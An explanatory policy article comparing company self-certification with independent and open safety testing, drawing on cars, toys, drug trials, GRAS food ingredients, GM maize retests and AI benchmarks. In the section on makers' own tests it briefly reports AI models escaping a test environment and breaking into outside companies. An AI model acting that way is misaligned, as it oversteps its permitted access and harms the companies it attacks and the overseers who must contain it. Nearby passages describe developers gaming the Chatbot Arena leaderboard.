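# Open, independent safety testing of biotech and AI products as an alternative to company self-certification

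## What self-certification is and what open safety testing would replace

In self-certification, the maker of a product decides, on its own evidence, that the product meets a safety requirement. Carmakers in the United States do this, as do the makers of many food ingredients and most AI models. The maker runs the tests, or hires someone to run them under its direction, and declares the product fit for sale. Regulators often accept that declaration without repeating the tests. Under open safety testing, people outside the company's control would test the product and publish their methods and data so that others could find their mistakes.

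Many existing arrangements fall somewhere between the two, and the terms for them are used inconsistently. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary. A first party provides the product. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does, and this category includes regulators because they act for consumers and the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A check done on the maker's behalf and under its control is still a first-party check, even if an outside consultant does it. Everyday usage is looser, and most people would call a government laboratory a third party so long as the government neither makes nor buys the product.

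### Four arrangements

Cars are the plainest example of self-certification. No American agency has to approve the safety of a new model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the law requires only "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The standards include test procedures, but these govern the agency's own tests, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a formal notice. A company may base its certification on other evidence. The government checks compliance later, through a testing programme NHTSA has run since 1968.

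Under delegated certification, a regulator keeps legal responsibility for approval but lets the maker's employees do part of the checking. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may authorise an aircraft manufacturer to approve design changes in its own products, as FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the arrangement. The rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, describes the people who do the approving as an identifiable group of at least two individuals within the authorised organisation.

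Third-party assessment means testing, evaluation or audit by an organisation that neither makes nor buys the product. For example, an outside laboratory must test nearly every children's product on the US market, including toys, and must test it again if the maker changes it materially. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted more than 600 laboratories to do this testing, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*. The company still chooses the laboratory, and CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* advises small firms to collect two or three estimates, "as with any major purchase". The laboratory supplies the test results, but the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate, according to CPSC's *FAQs Certification and Third Party Testing*.

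Open-science testing is third-party testing whose protocol, data and analysis are public, so that others can check or repeat it. In a familiar example, academic researchers test chatbots for bias by writing a set of prompts, running them on several companies' models, and publishing the prompts, answers and scoring code. Another group can then repeat the test and see whether it gets the same results. Plenty of outside testing doesn't meet this standard. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) collected 248 sources of test results that appeared after models were released, 211 of them wholly from third parties, and made its own dataset public, but it also notes that AI evaluations often lack a systematic and reproducible method.

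### Why a maker's own test is weak evidence

A company that tests its own product stands to gain if the product passes, and it can mislead the public without reporting a false number. It chooses what to compare the product with, whom to test it on, how long to run the test, and what counts as success. It then decides which results to disclose.

Trials of psychiatric drugs give an unusually clean measure of how much it matters who funds a trial, because different funders have often paid to test the same pair of drugs against each other. The economist Tamar Oostrom compared the results of such trials. Wyeth, a drug company, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next 15 years or so paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. All the trials were randomised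 and double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used the available double-blind trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics to compare how the same drug performed against the same rivals in trials with different funders. A drug looked 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer was involved, a gain of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. It was also 73 percent more likely to rank as the most effective drug in its trial.

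Most of that gap came from which trials were published. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug had done well, and the effect shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Trial design explained little of the gap. Trials with different funders were similar in length, dosage and enrolment, and in the age, sex and illness of their patients. Design may still matter, though. The comparison holds the rival drug fixed, but Oostrom finds separately that companies tend to choose weaker rivals, which would give them an advantage that the 49 percent leaves out. The data also omit some features of the trials.

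AI developers can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers and journalists watch closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model there in private and let only the best score appear. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, along a normal curve, the top score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value, even though every vote was genuine. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, which is a reason to read the paper's complaints about favouritism with some care,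 but it doesn't affect the statistical point.

Companies can leave out safety failures even more easily than poor scores, because outsiders may not know there was anything to report. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, unnoticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for government-licensed private testers, and the two are arguing for a bill to create them. Their narrow point about disclosure seems right, since voluntary disclosures don't show how many other incidents there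 might have been.

### What the maker brings

There is a serious case for leaving much of this work with the makers, who know their products better than outsiders can and have some information that nobody else does. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that AI developers issued at release with later outside sources. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers did. But only developers can speak with authority about where their training data came from, what a model cost, what infrastructure it ran on, or how data labelers and content moderators worked. In interviews, developers told the researchers that such disclosures get low priority unless customers or regulators want them. Outside testers cannot fill that gap with more testing, so someone has to make developers disclose the information.

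Companies also pay for most testing. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million and industry's share of trials at about 70 percent. Without the manufacturers, many tests would not happen, including some whose results others now use at almost no cost.

Liability also gives companies good reason to test honestly. A car maker that fails to report a defect to NHTSA or to its customers may face civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation, and it must generally repair the defect at its own expense. This incentive is strongest where failures are visible and easy to trace, as when a brake hose bursts. It is weaker where harm takes decades to appear or has many possible causes, as is usually the case with food. It is also weaker where the damage could exceed what the developer can pay, as with an AI model that might help somebody build a weapon.

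The maker's evidence should count in any safety decision, but it is a problem when it is the only evidence and nobody else can examine it.

### Independence and openness

Proposals to replace self-certification tend to combine two different remedies, independence (who does the testing) and openness (who can check the test afterwards).

The toy laboratory is independent but not open. It reports to the firm that hired it, which keeps the records, and parents cannot inspect the protocol or data. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor can be independent without being impartial, for instance because the company under audit pays the bill. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this conflict of interest. Chatbot Arena had outside organisers and a voting public, but the developers whose models it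 ranked could still withhold a bad score. Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score and never let developers withdraw one, rather than asking for a more independent tester.

Openness without independence is less common, but drug trials come close. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been entered in a public registry in advance. A company could still design, fund and run the trial of its own drug, but a disappointing trial would now leave a public record. Oostrom finds that the reported advantage of manufacturers' drugs was smaller after the rule, and smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Other disclosure norms were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Registration is also a limited form of openness, since a registry entry reveals far less than the patients'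 data would. Even so, the reported advantage fell while manufacturers were still funding trials of their own drugs.

Openness can also make a test less reliable, because a developer can train its model on the questions once they are public. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of data from the Arena, and its win rate on a related set of questions rose from 23.5 percent to 49.9 percent. They interpreted this as adaptation to the Arena rather than a general improvement. A tester of AI models may therefore have to withhold some questions, at least until the test is over, and publish enough of the method for others to judge it. Drug and food researchers hardly face this problem, because publishing a test does not change how a molecule behaves in it.

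### Safety that distrustful parties can agree on

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* that closed technology cannot let parties who distrust each other agree that it is safe. He accepts that closed technology can be very safe, and gives aircraft as an example.

Passengers who cannot inspect an aircraft themselves have to rely on the manufacturer, the regulator or the government behind the regulator. This works as long as everyone relies on the same people. But if one country trusts the regulator and its rival believes the regulator would lie, the rival has no grounds for calling the aircraft safe, even if it is. If the design and the evidence are open, each country can send its own experts to check them, and neither has to take the other's word.

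In an example from AI, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off access to Fable 5, then the company's most capable publicly released model, on national security grounds. Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous and said the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Gillian Hadfield, Freedman's co-author and another advocate of licensed private testers, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that there was "no neutral way to settle it". Both parties had technical staff and had run tests or seen results, but neither had evidence that the other was bound to accept.

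Buterin's argument is limited because few people can read a toxicology study or audit a chip. Most of the public will still have to trust somebody, and openness mainly gives them more choice of whom to trust. That choice is most valuable where trust has broken down. His proposal also demands more than open testing, because he wants the technology itself to be open to inspection. An open test of a closed product provides only some of that openness. Outsiders can repeat the test if they can obtain the product, which is simple for a toy but impossible for an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access.

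### Four questions about any test

The toy laboratory shows that labels such as "independent" and "third-party" are less informative than they appear. Four questions give a better sense of how far to trust a safety claim.

- Who chooses and pays the tester?
- What may the tester see?
- What does the tester or the company publish?
- Who must act on the result?

A toy manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product, but the laboratory must be one the government has accepted. The laboratory has access to the toy or its parts, and the public doesn't see the test report. The manufacturer is not allowed to issue its certificate without passing results. In academic tests of chatbots, the company neither chooses nor pays the researchers, who can publish everything but usually see only what a customer sees. No one has to act on their findings. Recent state laws and bills in Congress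 on AI audits are largely attempts to change that.

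## Food ingredients that US companies may declare safe themselves

A US company can add a new ingredient to food without asking or telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it concludes that experts generally recognise the ingredient as safe. The company may need no outside testing or review, whereas a toy company needs passing results from an outside laboratory before it can certify its product.

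### The 1958 exemption

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 made companies obtain FDA's approval before using a new food additive, much as they must for a drug. But Congress excluded any substance that is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, from the definition of "food additive". Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), a nonprofit that wants the law changed, says the exemption was meant for common food ingredients. Salt and the caffeine in cola are both GRAS. A new substance can also qualify, however, if the scientific evidence is good enough.

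*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) sets out the two parts of the legal test for "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). "Safe" means that competent scientists are reasonably certain the substance does no harm in its intended use. "Generally recognized" means that its safety is common knowledge among the scientists who study such substances. A GRAS claim should therefore rest on evidence the field already has. But a company may reach its conclusion in private, leaving those scientists no chance to object.

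In earlier decades, FDA made many formal GRAS determinations itself and wrote them into its regulations. In 1997 it proposed inviting companies to submit their own conclusions instead, and it followed this approach until finalizing it in 2016. Notification was always voluntary. Consumers Union, an advocacy group, complained in 2016 that companies could still introduce new substances "in secret", according to Food Politics' *The FDA's unfortunate ruling on GRAS regulations*.

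A company using the exemption first assembles a file on the ingredient. The file covers what the substance is, how the company makes it, what impurities it contains, how much of it people will probably eat, and what scientists know about its toxicity and potential to cause allergies. An employee, a consultant, or a panel of experts convened by the company then judges whether the file shows the ingredient to be GRAS. If they decide it does, the company may start selling the ingredient without disclosing the file.

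A company may instead send FDA a notice with its reasoning and evidence, which FDA posts online. The agency reviews the notice but makes no determination of its own. It may reply that it has "no questions" or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion. In the second case, the company decides how to proceed. The company can also ask FDA to stop evaluating the notice before the agency replies.

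A standing panel run by the industry's trade association, the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, assesses many flavourings separately and has judged more than 2,700 so far. The panel publishes its decisions in a trade magazine, without the reasoning or the safety data, and FDA monitors the decisions but does not review them.

### Who makes the judgement

Neltner and colleagues reviewed 451 notices that companies sent to FDA between 1997 and 2012, and recorded who had made the safety determination in each. The manufacturer's own employees made 101 of the determinations (22.4 percent), employees of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made 60 (13.3 percent), and expert panels selected by the manufacturer or its consultant made the other 290 (64.3 percent). The researchers found none made by a standing panel selected by a third party, the arrangement they thought least likely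 to involve a conflict of interest.

The 290 panels averaged 3.5 members each. Ten of the 216 people who served on them held 433 of the 1,004 seats. At least 1 of these ten people was present on each of 225 panels, and one of them, a consultant and emeritus professor, sat on 128.

Neltner and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves any determination was wrong. They did not assess the evidence behind the decisions, and they knew who employed or selected the reviewers but not what other interests the reviewers had. Three of the six researchers worked for Pew. Still, the study is essentially a count from public documents, so others can repeat it.

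Knowing how much the conflicts of interest affect the conclusions would be more useful. Oostrom could estimate this for psychiatric drugs, but few comparisons are possible for food ingredients because often only the maker has evaluated them.

A 2023 follow-up, *Out of balance*, found that companies relied on their own employees in up to 39 percent of the notices it examined, and on the employees of a hired firm in up to 23 percent. FDA has issued guidance on how to convene a panel, but the guidance does not address conflicts of interest where a company uses no panel, so a company that finds the advice burdensome can let an employee decide instead.

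### Soy leghemoglobin

Leghemoglobin is a protein that stores oxygen in the root nodules of soybean plants. It carries heme, the iron-containing molecule that myoglobin carries in beef and that produces much of the flavour of cooked meat. Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based burgers, produces the protein in a genetically modified yeast. In 2014 a panel of food-safety experts reviewed the company's data and agreed unanimously that the protein was "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), according to Impossible Foods' *Setting the Record Straight Regarding the Center for Food Safety*.

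The company could have begun selling at that point, but instead it sent FDA a notice on 4 September 2014. FDA replied with a long list of questions, which the company's lawyer answered on 29 May 2015 in *Response to FDA Questions* (Yingling, 2015).

The notice cited the long history of people eating soy protein. FDA pointed out that people do not commonly eat soybean roots, and asked for information relevant to leghemoglobin itself. The company replied that it had searched the literature exhaustively and could not document widespread consumption of the root nodules. It argued that leghemoglobin resembles myoglobin because the two proteins have much the same three-dimensional structure, bind oxygen in the same way, and release an identical heme molecule when cooked.

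FDA also wanted to know what else was in the ingredient, since leghemoglobin made up only about 73 percent of it. The company identified various yeast proteins, each below 1 percent of the total protein. A few had no known function. The company expected them all to be safe because animals had eaten the whole yeast without apparent harm.

On allergies, a University of Nebraska specialist the company had enlisted found that leghemoglobin did not resemble known allergens and that pepsin, a stomach enzyme, easily digested it. The FDA asked whether the experiment had used so much pepsin that the protein looked more digestible than it was.

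In the notice, the company had also assumed that products containing the ingredient would take 1 percent of the market for beef, pork and poultry. FDA asked for a calculation at 100 percent. The company calculated about 564 milligrams of leghemoglobin per person per day, which matches its estimate of the myoglobin in the meat people would give up. It added that nobody should expect its product to replace all meat.

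FDA staff wrote that the company's arguments "individually and collectively, do not establish the safety" of the protein, or general recognition of its safety. The food blog Living Maxwell quotes this from a document the staff prepared for a telephone call on 3 August 2015. The company withdrew the notice on 10 November and launched the burger in 2016 based on its own safety determination, as the law allowed.

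For the next year, people eating the burger were unaware of FDA's doubts, which the company knew about. Campaigners and the New York Times then obtained the documents through freedom of information requests and published them in August 2017. FDA had concluded that the evidence did not show the protein to be safe, not that it was harmful, but customers might still have wanted to know. The company stood by its ingredient.

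FDA received a second notice on 3 October 2017, according to the agency's reply letter, *GRAS Notice No. GRN 000737*. This time the company had results from animal tests, which FDA does not require. FDA put the data online that December. The company amended the notice six times, partly to tell FDA that two scientific articles had been published. In July 2018 FDA replied that it had no questions.

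Impossible Foods can fairly say that its panel reached the right answer in 2014. But the company had more evidence in 2018 than the panel had seen, and by then it had sold the burger for roughly two years. It was also one of the more careful companies, because it voluntarily submitted a notice for FDA to review. If it had not, FDA would have asked no questions and there would have been no documents for anyone to request.

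### Speed, liability and expert panels

Defenders of the system say it lets companies bring new ingredients to market quickly. In *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026), the law firm Haynes Boone says the system allows flexibility for novel ingredients and is concerned that compulsory notices would overwhelm FDA and cause delays. This concern is reasonable, because FDA took more than nine months over the second leghemoglobin notice, and a small firm might run out of money in that time. Food Safety Magazine (2026) adds that several companies in one supply chain might have to file for the same ingredient, and that filing would not give any of them regulatory certainty.

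These are good arguments against making every company wait for approval, but much weaker ones against making a company send FDA any file it based its decision on.

Some companies have used an ingredient without determining that the use was generally recognized as safe (GRAS). FDA had affirmed caffeine as GRAS in cola-type drinks but not in alcoholic ones. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the agency asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use was GRAS, and none had. Neltner and colleagues found no other occasion between 1997 and 2012 when FDA had asked to see a determination that a company had not submitted.

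That case also counts against the argument from liability. The harm from those drinks was sudden and easy to connect to the product, so liability should have worked about as well there as it ever does with food. Trans fat did its damage slowly, and a person with heart disease would struggle to show which company's pastry had contributed to it. Neltner and colleagues listed trans fat among common GRAS ingredients in 2013, and FDA did not withdraw that status from its main source, partially hydrogenated oils, until 2015.

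In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, a defender of the expert panels replied that critics "should be pleased" to see the emeritus professor on so many panels, since he or she was a former editor of a leading toxicology journal. Neltner and colleagues accept that regular panellists may know the criteria well. But the objection was to who picks the panel, and the professor's credentials do not address that. The leghemoglobin panel was unanimous, yet FDA's own staff found the safety case inadequate less than a year after receiving it.

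It is hard to say how well companies judge the safety of ingredients they never report to FDA. In 2011, Neltner and other researchers estimated that there were about 1,000 of these, out of more than 10,000 additives allowed in food. The figure is old and rough, and FDA does not know the true number (Henderson 2026, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*). FDA has named cases in which it learned of a potentially unsafe or unlawful use only after the product was on sale or people had reported harm. These include tara flour, the herb ashwagandha, the cannabis compound delta-8 THC and caffeinated alcoholic drinks.

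A few bad cases can't establish a failure rate, and most unnotified ingredients may well be harmless. However, some of the notices that companies did send fell short. Impossible Foods withdrew its first notice, and FDA found a 2011 notice from a maker of caffeinated alcohol insufficient. The files that companies chose not to send are probably no stronger, because a company with a weak case has more reason to avoid FDA's questions.

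### The federal proposal in December 2026

As of December 2026, companies may still declare an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without telling anyone. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered FDA to explore a rule that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway" (quoted in Mondaq's *Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*). FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026 and asked for comments by 9 December. According to Beach's *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule* (2026), FDA has since extended that deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time.

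Under the proposal, companies could still determine for themselves that an ingredient is safe, but they would have to notify FDA of their conclusions, with exceptions for ingredients that the agency has already reviewed and for some traditional foods. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the most detailed of the law firms' accounts, explains that a company could still sell the ingredient before it filed a notice and while FDA was reading it. The company would also still choose and pay whoever made the determination. FDA and the public would, however, gain access to the evidence for new ingredients.

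The penalty for ignoring the rule is slight. FDA says it would consider a missing notice when choosing which ingredients to investigate, but it does not claim that the omission alone would make the food illegal. A company that withdrew its notice, as Impossible Foods did in 2015, would no longer meet the requirement but could apparently keep selling the food.

Makers of ingredients already on the market would have a year after the rule takes effect to tell FDA what the substance is, how they use it, and that it was on sale beforehand, but they would not have to explain why they think it is safe. FDA would post these submissions on a public list, which would at last show roughly how many such ingredients there are. The consumer group CSPI (2026) called the proposal "an important step forward" but objected that FDA would still lack full information about the chemicals now in food.

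Before the proposal came out, an industry lawyer said in AgFunderNews' *Self-GRAS proposal now expected in December* that a final rule was unlikely before late 2028 or 2029. Companies would have to start sending full notices about 20 months after the final rule, around mid-2030 at the earliest. The same lawyer complained that FDA already knows of ingredients whose GRAS status is highly questionable and "does nothing". If the lawyer is right, more notices will help only when FDA has the staff and the will to act on them.

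The courts may also stop the rule. FDA stated in 2016 that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notices, and AGG's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), another law firm's briefing, predicts a serious legal challenge. FDA now argues that it needs the notices to enforce the ban on unapproved additives, and that its general power to make rules for efficient enforcement lets it require them. Kennedy has asked Congress for more authority.

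A Senate bill, the Better Food Disclosure Act, would add the missing penalty. JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS* explains that the bill would treat a GRAS substance as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if it did not meet the bill's listing requirements. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make manufacturers disclose the safety data for chemicals that never went through FDA's formal review, including those already in food. That bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026.

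## Publicly funded retests of genetically modified maize and the dispute over pesticide studies

A company that wants to sell genetically modified (GM) maize in the European Union must submit its safety evidence and wait for approval, whereas a US company can decide for itself that a new food ingredient is safe without telling anyone. But the maize company still runs the safety studies itself or pays a laboratory to run them. In 2012 a French university team challenged the evidence for one GM maize with its own experiment, and publicly funded scientists later retested the same maize.

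### The 2012 rat study

NK603 is a maize that Monsanto modified to survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in its weedkiller Roundup. The company fed the maize to rats for 90 days. Some measures of liver and kidney function differed between these rats and rats fed ordinary maize, but Monsanto judged that the differences were not "biologically meaningful". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses such products for the EU, agreed.

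Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and his colleagues suspected that the differences were early signs of disease, so they ran a similar experiment for two years. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes 200 rats in 20 groups of ten, separated by sex. For each sex, one control group ate ordinary maize. Three groups ate NK603 as 11, 22 or 33 percent of their diet, three ate the same amounts of NK603 from fields sprayed with Roundup, and three had Roundup in their drinking water.

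The team reported that treated females died at two to three times the rate of the controls and developed large mammary tumours earlier and more often. Treated males had up to four times as many large tumours as control males, and more liver damage. The team concluded that a thorough safety evaluation of GM foods and pesticides requires two-year trials.

Most of the criticism concerned group size and the strain of rat. Female Sprague-Dawley rats often develop mammary tumours whatever they eat. Five of the ten control females had them, compared with six to ten in each treated group. A difference between five rats and seven can easily arise by chance. The same control group also served for all nine comparisons, so if those ten rats were unusually healthy, every treatment would look harmful. The control males had one large tumour in total, so "up to four times" as many means only a few tumours.

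Kidney disease in males did not rise steadily with the dose of Roundup. Three control males had marked or severe disease, compared with six at the lowest dose, five at the middle dose and three at the highest. Séralini and colleagues suggest that Roundup disrupts hormones in a way that doesn't increase in proportion to the dose. That is possible, but chance could also produce this pattern.

The team defended its group size by citing Monsanto's study, which had used the same strain and taken blood measurements from only ten rats per group. International guidelines ask for at least 50 rats of each sex per group in a cancer study, but the team said it had designed a study of general toxicity because nothing in earlier research suggested that GM food caused cancer. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a search for kidney and liver changes, but not of its claims about tumours and deaths,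 which made the study famous.

EFSA rejected the study in 2012 because of important shortcomings in its design and methodology, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Food and Chemical Toxicology, which had published it, retracted it in November 2013. The editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Testbiotech, a German group that campaigns for stricter control of GM crops, points out in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence* (2018) that experts affiliated with Monsanto were actively involved before the retraction. Another journal republished the paper in June 2014, and its editor noted that this implied no judgement of the content.

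Séralini's team was independent of Monsanto, but its experiment was too small to settle much. The team also had its own commitments, since most members were affiliated with CRIIGEN, a French association critical of how companies test GM crops.

### Three public programmes

Three publicly funded projects reported over the next few years. The EU's GRACE project studied MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. According to its *Final Report Summary*, GRACE ran for three and a half years with 19 partners in 13 countries. The *G-TwYST / GRACE Policy Brief* (2018) reports that it carried out four 90-day trials and one year-long trial. A second EU project, G-TwYST, retested NK603 between 2014 and 2018 and included a two-year trial. The French project GMO90+ fed MON810 and NK603 to rats for six months.

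The three projects cost about €15 million in total, according to both the French news service Inf'OGM, which is critical of GM crops, and the French Association for Plant Biotechnologies (AFBV, 2018), which supports them. Inf'OGM puts the cost of Séralini's study at €3 million. G-TwYST's contract was worth about €3.8 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *GMP Two Year Safety Testing* (2022).

AFBV says the authorities launched all three projects to confirm or refute Séralini's results, while Inf'OGM says people were wrong to expect the projects to do this. GRACE cannot have begun as a response to Séralini's study, because it started in June 2012, three months before the study appeared. G-TwYST was much closer to a response, because the European Commission cited the concerns raised by the study in its call for proposals. In the call, which is reproduced in G-TwYST's *Final Report Summary*,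 the Commission asked for at least one feeding trial of NK603 that followed EFSA's protocol, and for advice on whether such long trials were worth doing.

The Commission thus chose the product and the broad method, and a consortium mainly of universities and public institutes worked out the details. Before the trials began, the consortium held several rounds of consultation, each time emailing more than 700 people from regulators, industry, campaign groups and research institutes (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019, *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*). Seventy people from 19 countries took part at some stage and sent 158 written comments, which the team answered and published.

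In response to comments on its draft plans, the team added hormone measurements and a 90-day trial in which maize made up half the rats' diet. It also consulted people on its draft results, but they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the full draft reports. Afterwards, the team promised to make the raw data public through a database called CADIMA.

When a project announces its plans in advance, readers can also see what it leaves out. Schiemann, Steinberg and Salles (2014) wrote in *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion about the added value* that G-TwYST would run a two-year cancer study of MON810 as well, but the trials the project eventually reported were all of NK603.

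### What the new trials found

G-TwYST used 720 rats in its two-year trial and another 440 in two 90-day trials. The two-year trial compared a control diet containing ordinary maize with four diets containing 11 or 33 percent NK603 maize from sprayed or unsprayed fields. For each sex on each diet, the team followed 50 rats for up to two years and killed another 20 for examination after one year. Séralini had 10 rats in each group.

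It used Wistar rats, which develop fewer spontaneous tumours in most organs than Sprague-Dawley rats. The advantage was small for mammary tumours, which the team reports in 44 percent of its control females, compared with five in ten in Séralini's control group. The larger groups were probably a more important improvement than the change of strain.

The staff who fed and examined the rats did not know which diet each animal was on, but the pathologist who examined the tissues did. Steinberg and colleagues defend this as normal practice in toxicology, because a pathologist who knows which animals received the treatment can look harder for subtle damage. Yet one of the nine quality criteria that G-TwYST drew up for feeding trials is that staff analysing animal samples should not know the diets.

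Across the three trials, the team made 3,472 statistical comparisons between rats fed GM maize and rats fed ordinary maize. No more than about 5 percent showed a significant difference, which is the share expected by chance alone.

The team also tested whether the differences were larger than those normally found between groups of rats fed different kinds of ordinary maize. It could estimate the normal range because GRACE had already published data from the same animal laboratory. GRACE had suitable data only for measurements in the first six months, so the study coordinator judged whether any differences at 12 and 24 months mattered biologically.

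Males on the highest dose of Roundup-sprayed NK603 died significantly more often than the controls, with 28 premature deaths compared with 18. Pituitary tumours accounted for much of the difference, killing 17 of these rats and 12 controls. But the tumours were about equally common in the two groups, at 58 and 62 percent. The team noted that the males on this diet had grown unusually heavy in the second year, and that overfed rats tend to develop such tumours earlier and die younger. It concluded that the diet did not specifically cause the extra deaths.

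That explanation came after the result, and it does not explain why these males grew heavier. Chance seems the most likely explanation for the difference in mortality, since the team compared eight groups, and females on the same diet died less often than their controls. Readers who disagree can check the paper, which lists the week and cause of each death.

A trial of this size can miss quite large effects. If 10 percent of control rats develop a condition, groups of 50 have at least an 80 percent chance of revealing an increase only if the GM diet makes the condition at least 3.2 times as common. With groups of 100, the diet must still make it at least 2.4 times as common. For a condition that affects 1 percent of controls, detecting even a ninefold increase with the same probability would require about 100 rats of each sex per group. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large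 effects that Séralini reported from the maize, but weak evidence about small ones.

It did not retest Roundup in drinking water, which Séralini had used in three of his nine treatments. The maize contained at most 16 micrograms of glyphosate per kilogram, against an EU limit of 1,000. All the diets, including the control diet, contained more glyphosate than the maize, probably from other ingredients.

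The other projects found no harm either. *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences* (Schmidt, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2017) reports no deaths, signs of illness or significant differences in growth in two of GRACE's 90-day trials. GMO90+ researchers looked for early warnings of disease in the rats' gene activity and in the small molecules their bodies produced. They found no biologically significant differences between rats fed GM maize and rats fed ordinary maize, and no damage to the liver, kidneys or reproductive system, according to *MON 810 and NK603 GM Maize* (2018) from INRAE, the French public research institute whose predecessor led the work.

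### Whether anyone changed their mind

Testbiotech accepted that the NK603 diet had caused no clear signs of ill health, and said the team's use of standard methods made the study more robust. But it objected that farmers usually spray such maize more than once and at higher doses, and that crops now on sale often combine several modifications that nobody has tested together over a long period. It concluded that the result had limited value for judging GM food in general.

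Public funding did not persuade Testbiotech that the researchers were independent. The group had earlier claimed that five of the six coordinators of EU projects in this field had strong ties to institutions affiliated with the biotech industry. It also complained that campaign groups had no part in planning the study or choosing the scientists. The complaint about planning is too strong, because comments on the draft plans led to an extra trial, but the complaint about choosing the scientists seems fair.

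GMWatch, another campaign group, rejected the French result. It said GMO90+ had found significant differences but dismissed them without proper justification, and that six months was too short to detect long-term harm. Critics had made much the same complaints about Monsanto's own study.

The scientists concluded that regulators should ask for less animal testing. A 2013 EU regulation had made a 90-day rat study compulsory for each new GM crop. Steinberg and colleagues found no scientific basis for that requirement and no value in longer feeding studies unless researchers had a particular risk to look for. The EU kept the requirement. In 2024, EFSA's experts considered animal studies of another Monsanto-developed maize unnecessary, but the applicant had submitted a 90-day rat study because the regulation required it (*Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 94804*).

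The retests, which cost €15 million, narrowed the dispute but did not end it. A leading critic stopped arguing about whether this maize had harmed these rats and argued instead about what the result implied for other crops. That was useful, though perhaps less useful than the funders had hoped.

### The American exemption for plants that breeders could have produced

In 2020, while Europe argued about how to test GM crops, the US Department of Agriculture exempted plants from review if they had certain genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant met the criteria and proceed without telling the department, or ask for a letter confirming the exemption. The department reviews risks to plants and agriculture. The FDA is responsible for food safety and offers a consultation, which is also voluntary.

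In Glick's Inverse article *Scientists can't agree on how to test our future foods*, the plant geneticist Wayne Parrott says that the market "will not touch" a product that has not been through the FDA's consultation. Parrott also thinks the 2020 exemption, which covered a change to a single DNA letter and a deletion of any size, was safe because reputable studies have never found a toxin that arose from an unintended genetic change. Fred Gould, an evolutionary biologist, disagrees. He and his colleagues argue that even one changed letter could cause a plant to produce something harmful.

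They propose screening every new variety, however it was made, for unexpected changes in its genes and chemistry. Only varieties with a worrying or unexplained difference would go on to safety tests. Parrott replies that this would add costs, especially for public laboratories, without making anyone safer. G-TwYST tried such screening on a few NK603 samples. The variety, location and year all affected the maize, while the genetic modification had no major effect. The researchers also struggled to combine data from different field trials. Their pilot suggests that the method is feasible but would first require establishing how much ordinary maize varies.

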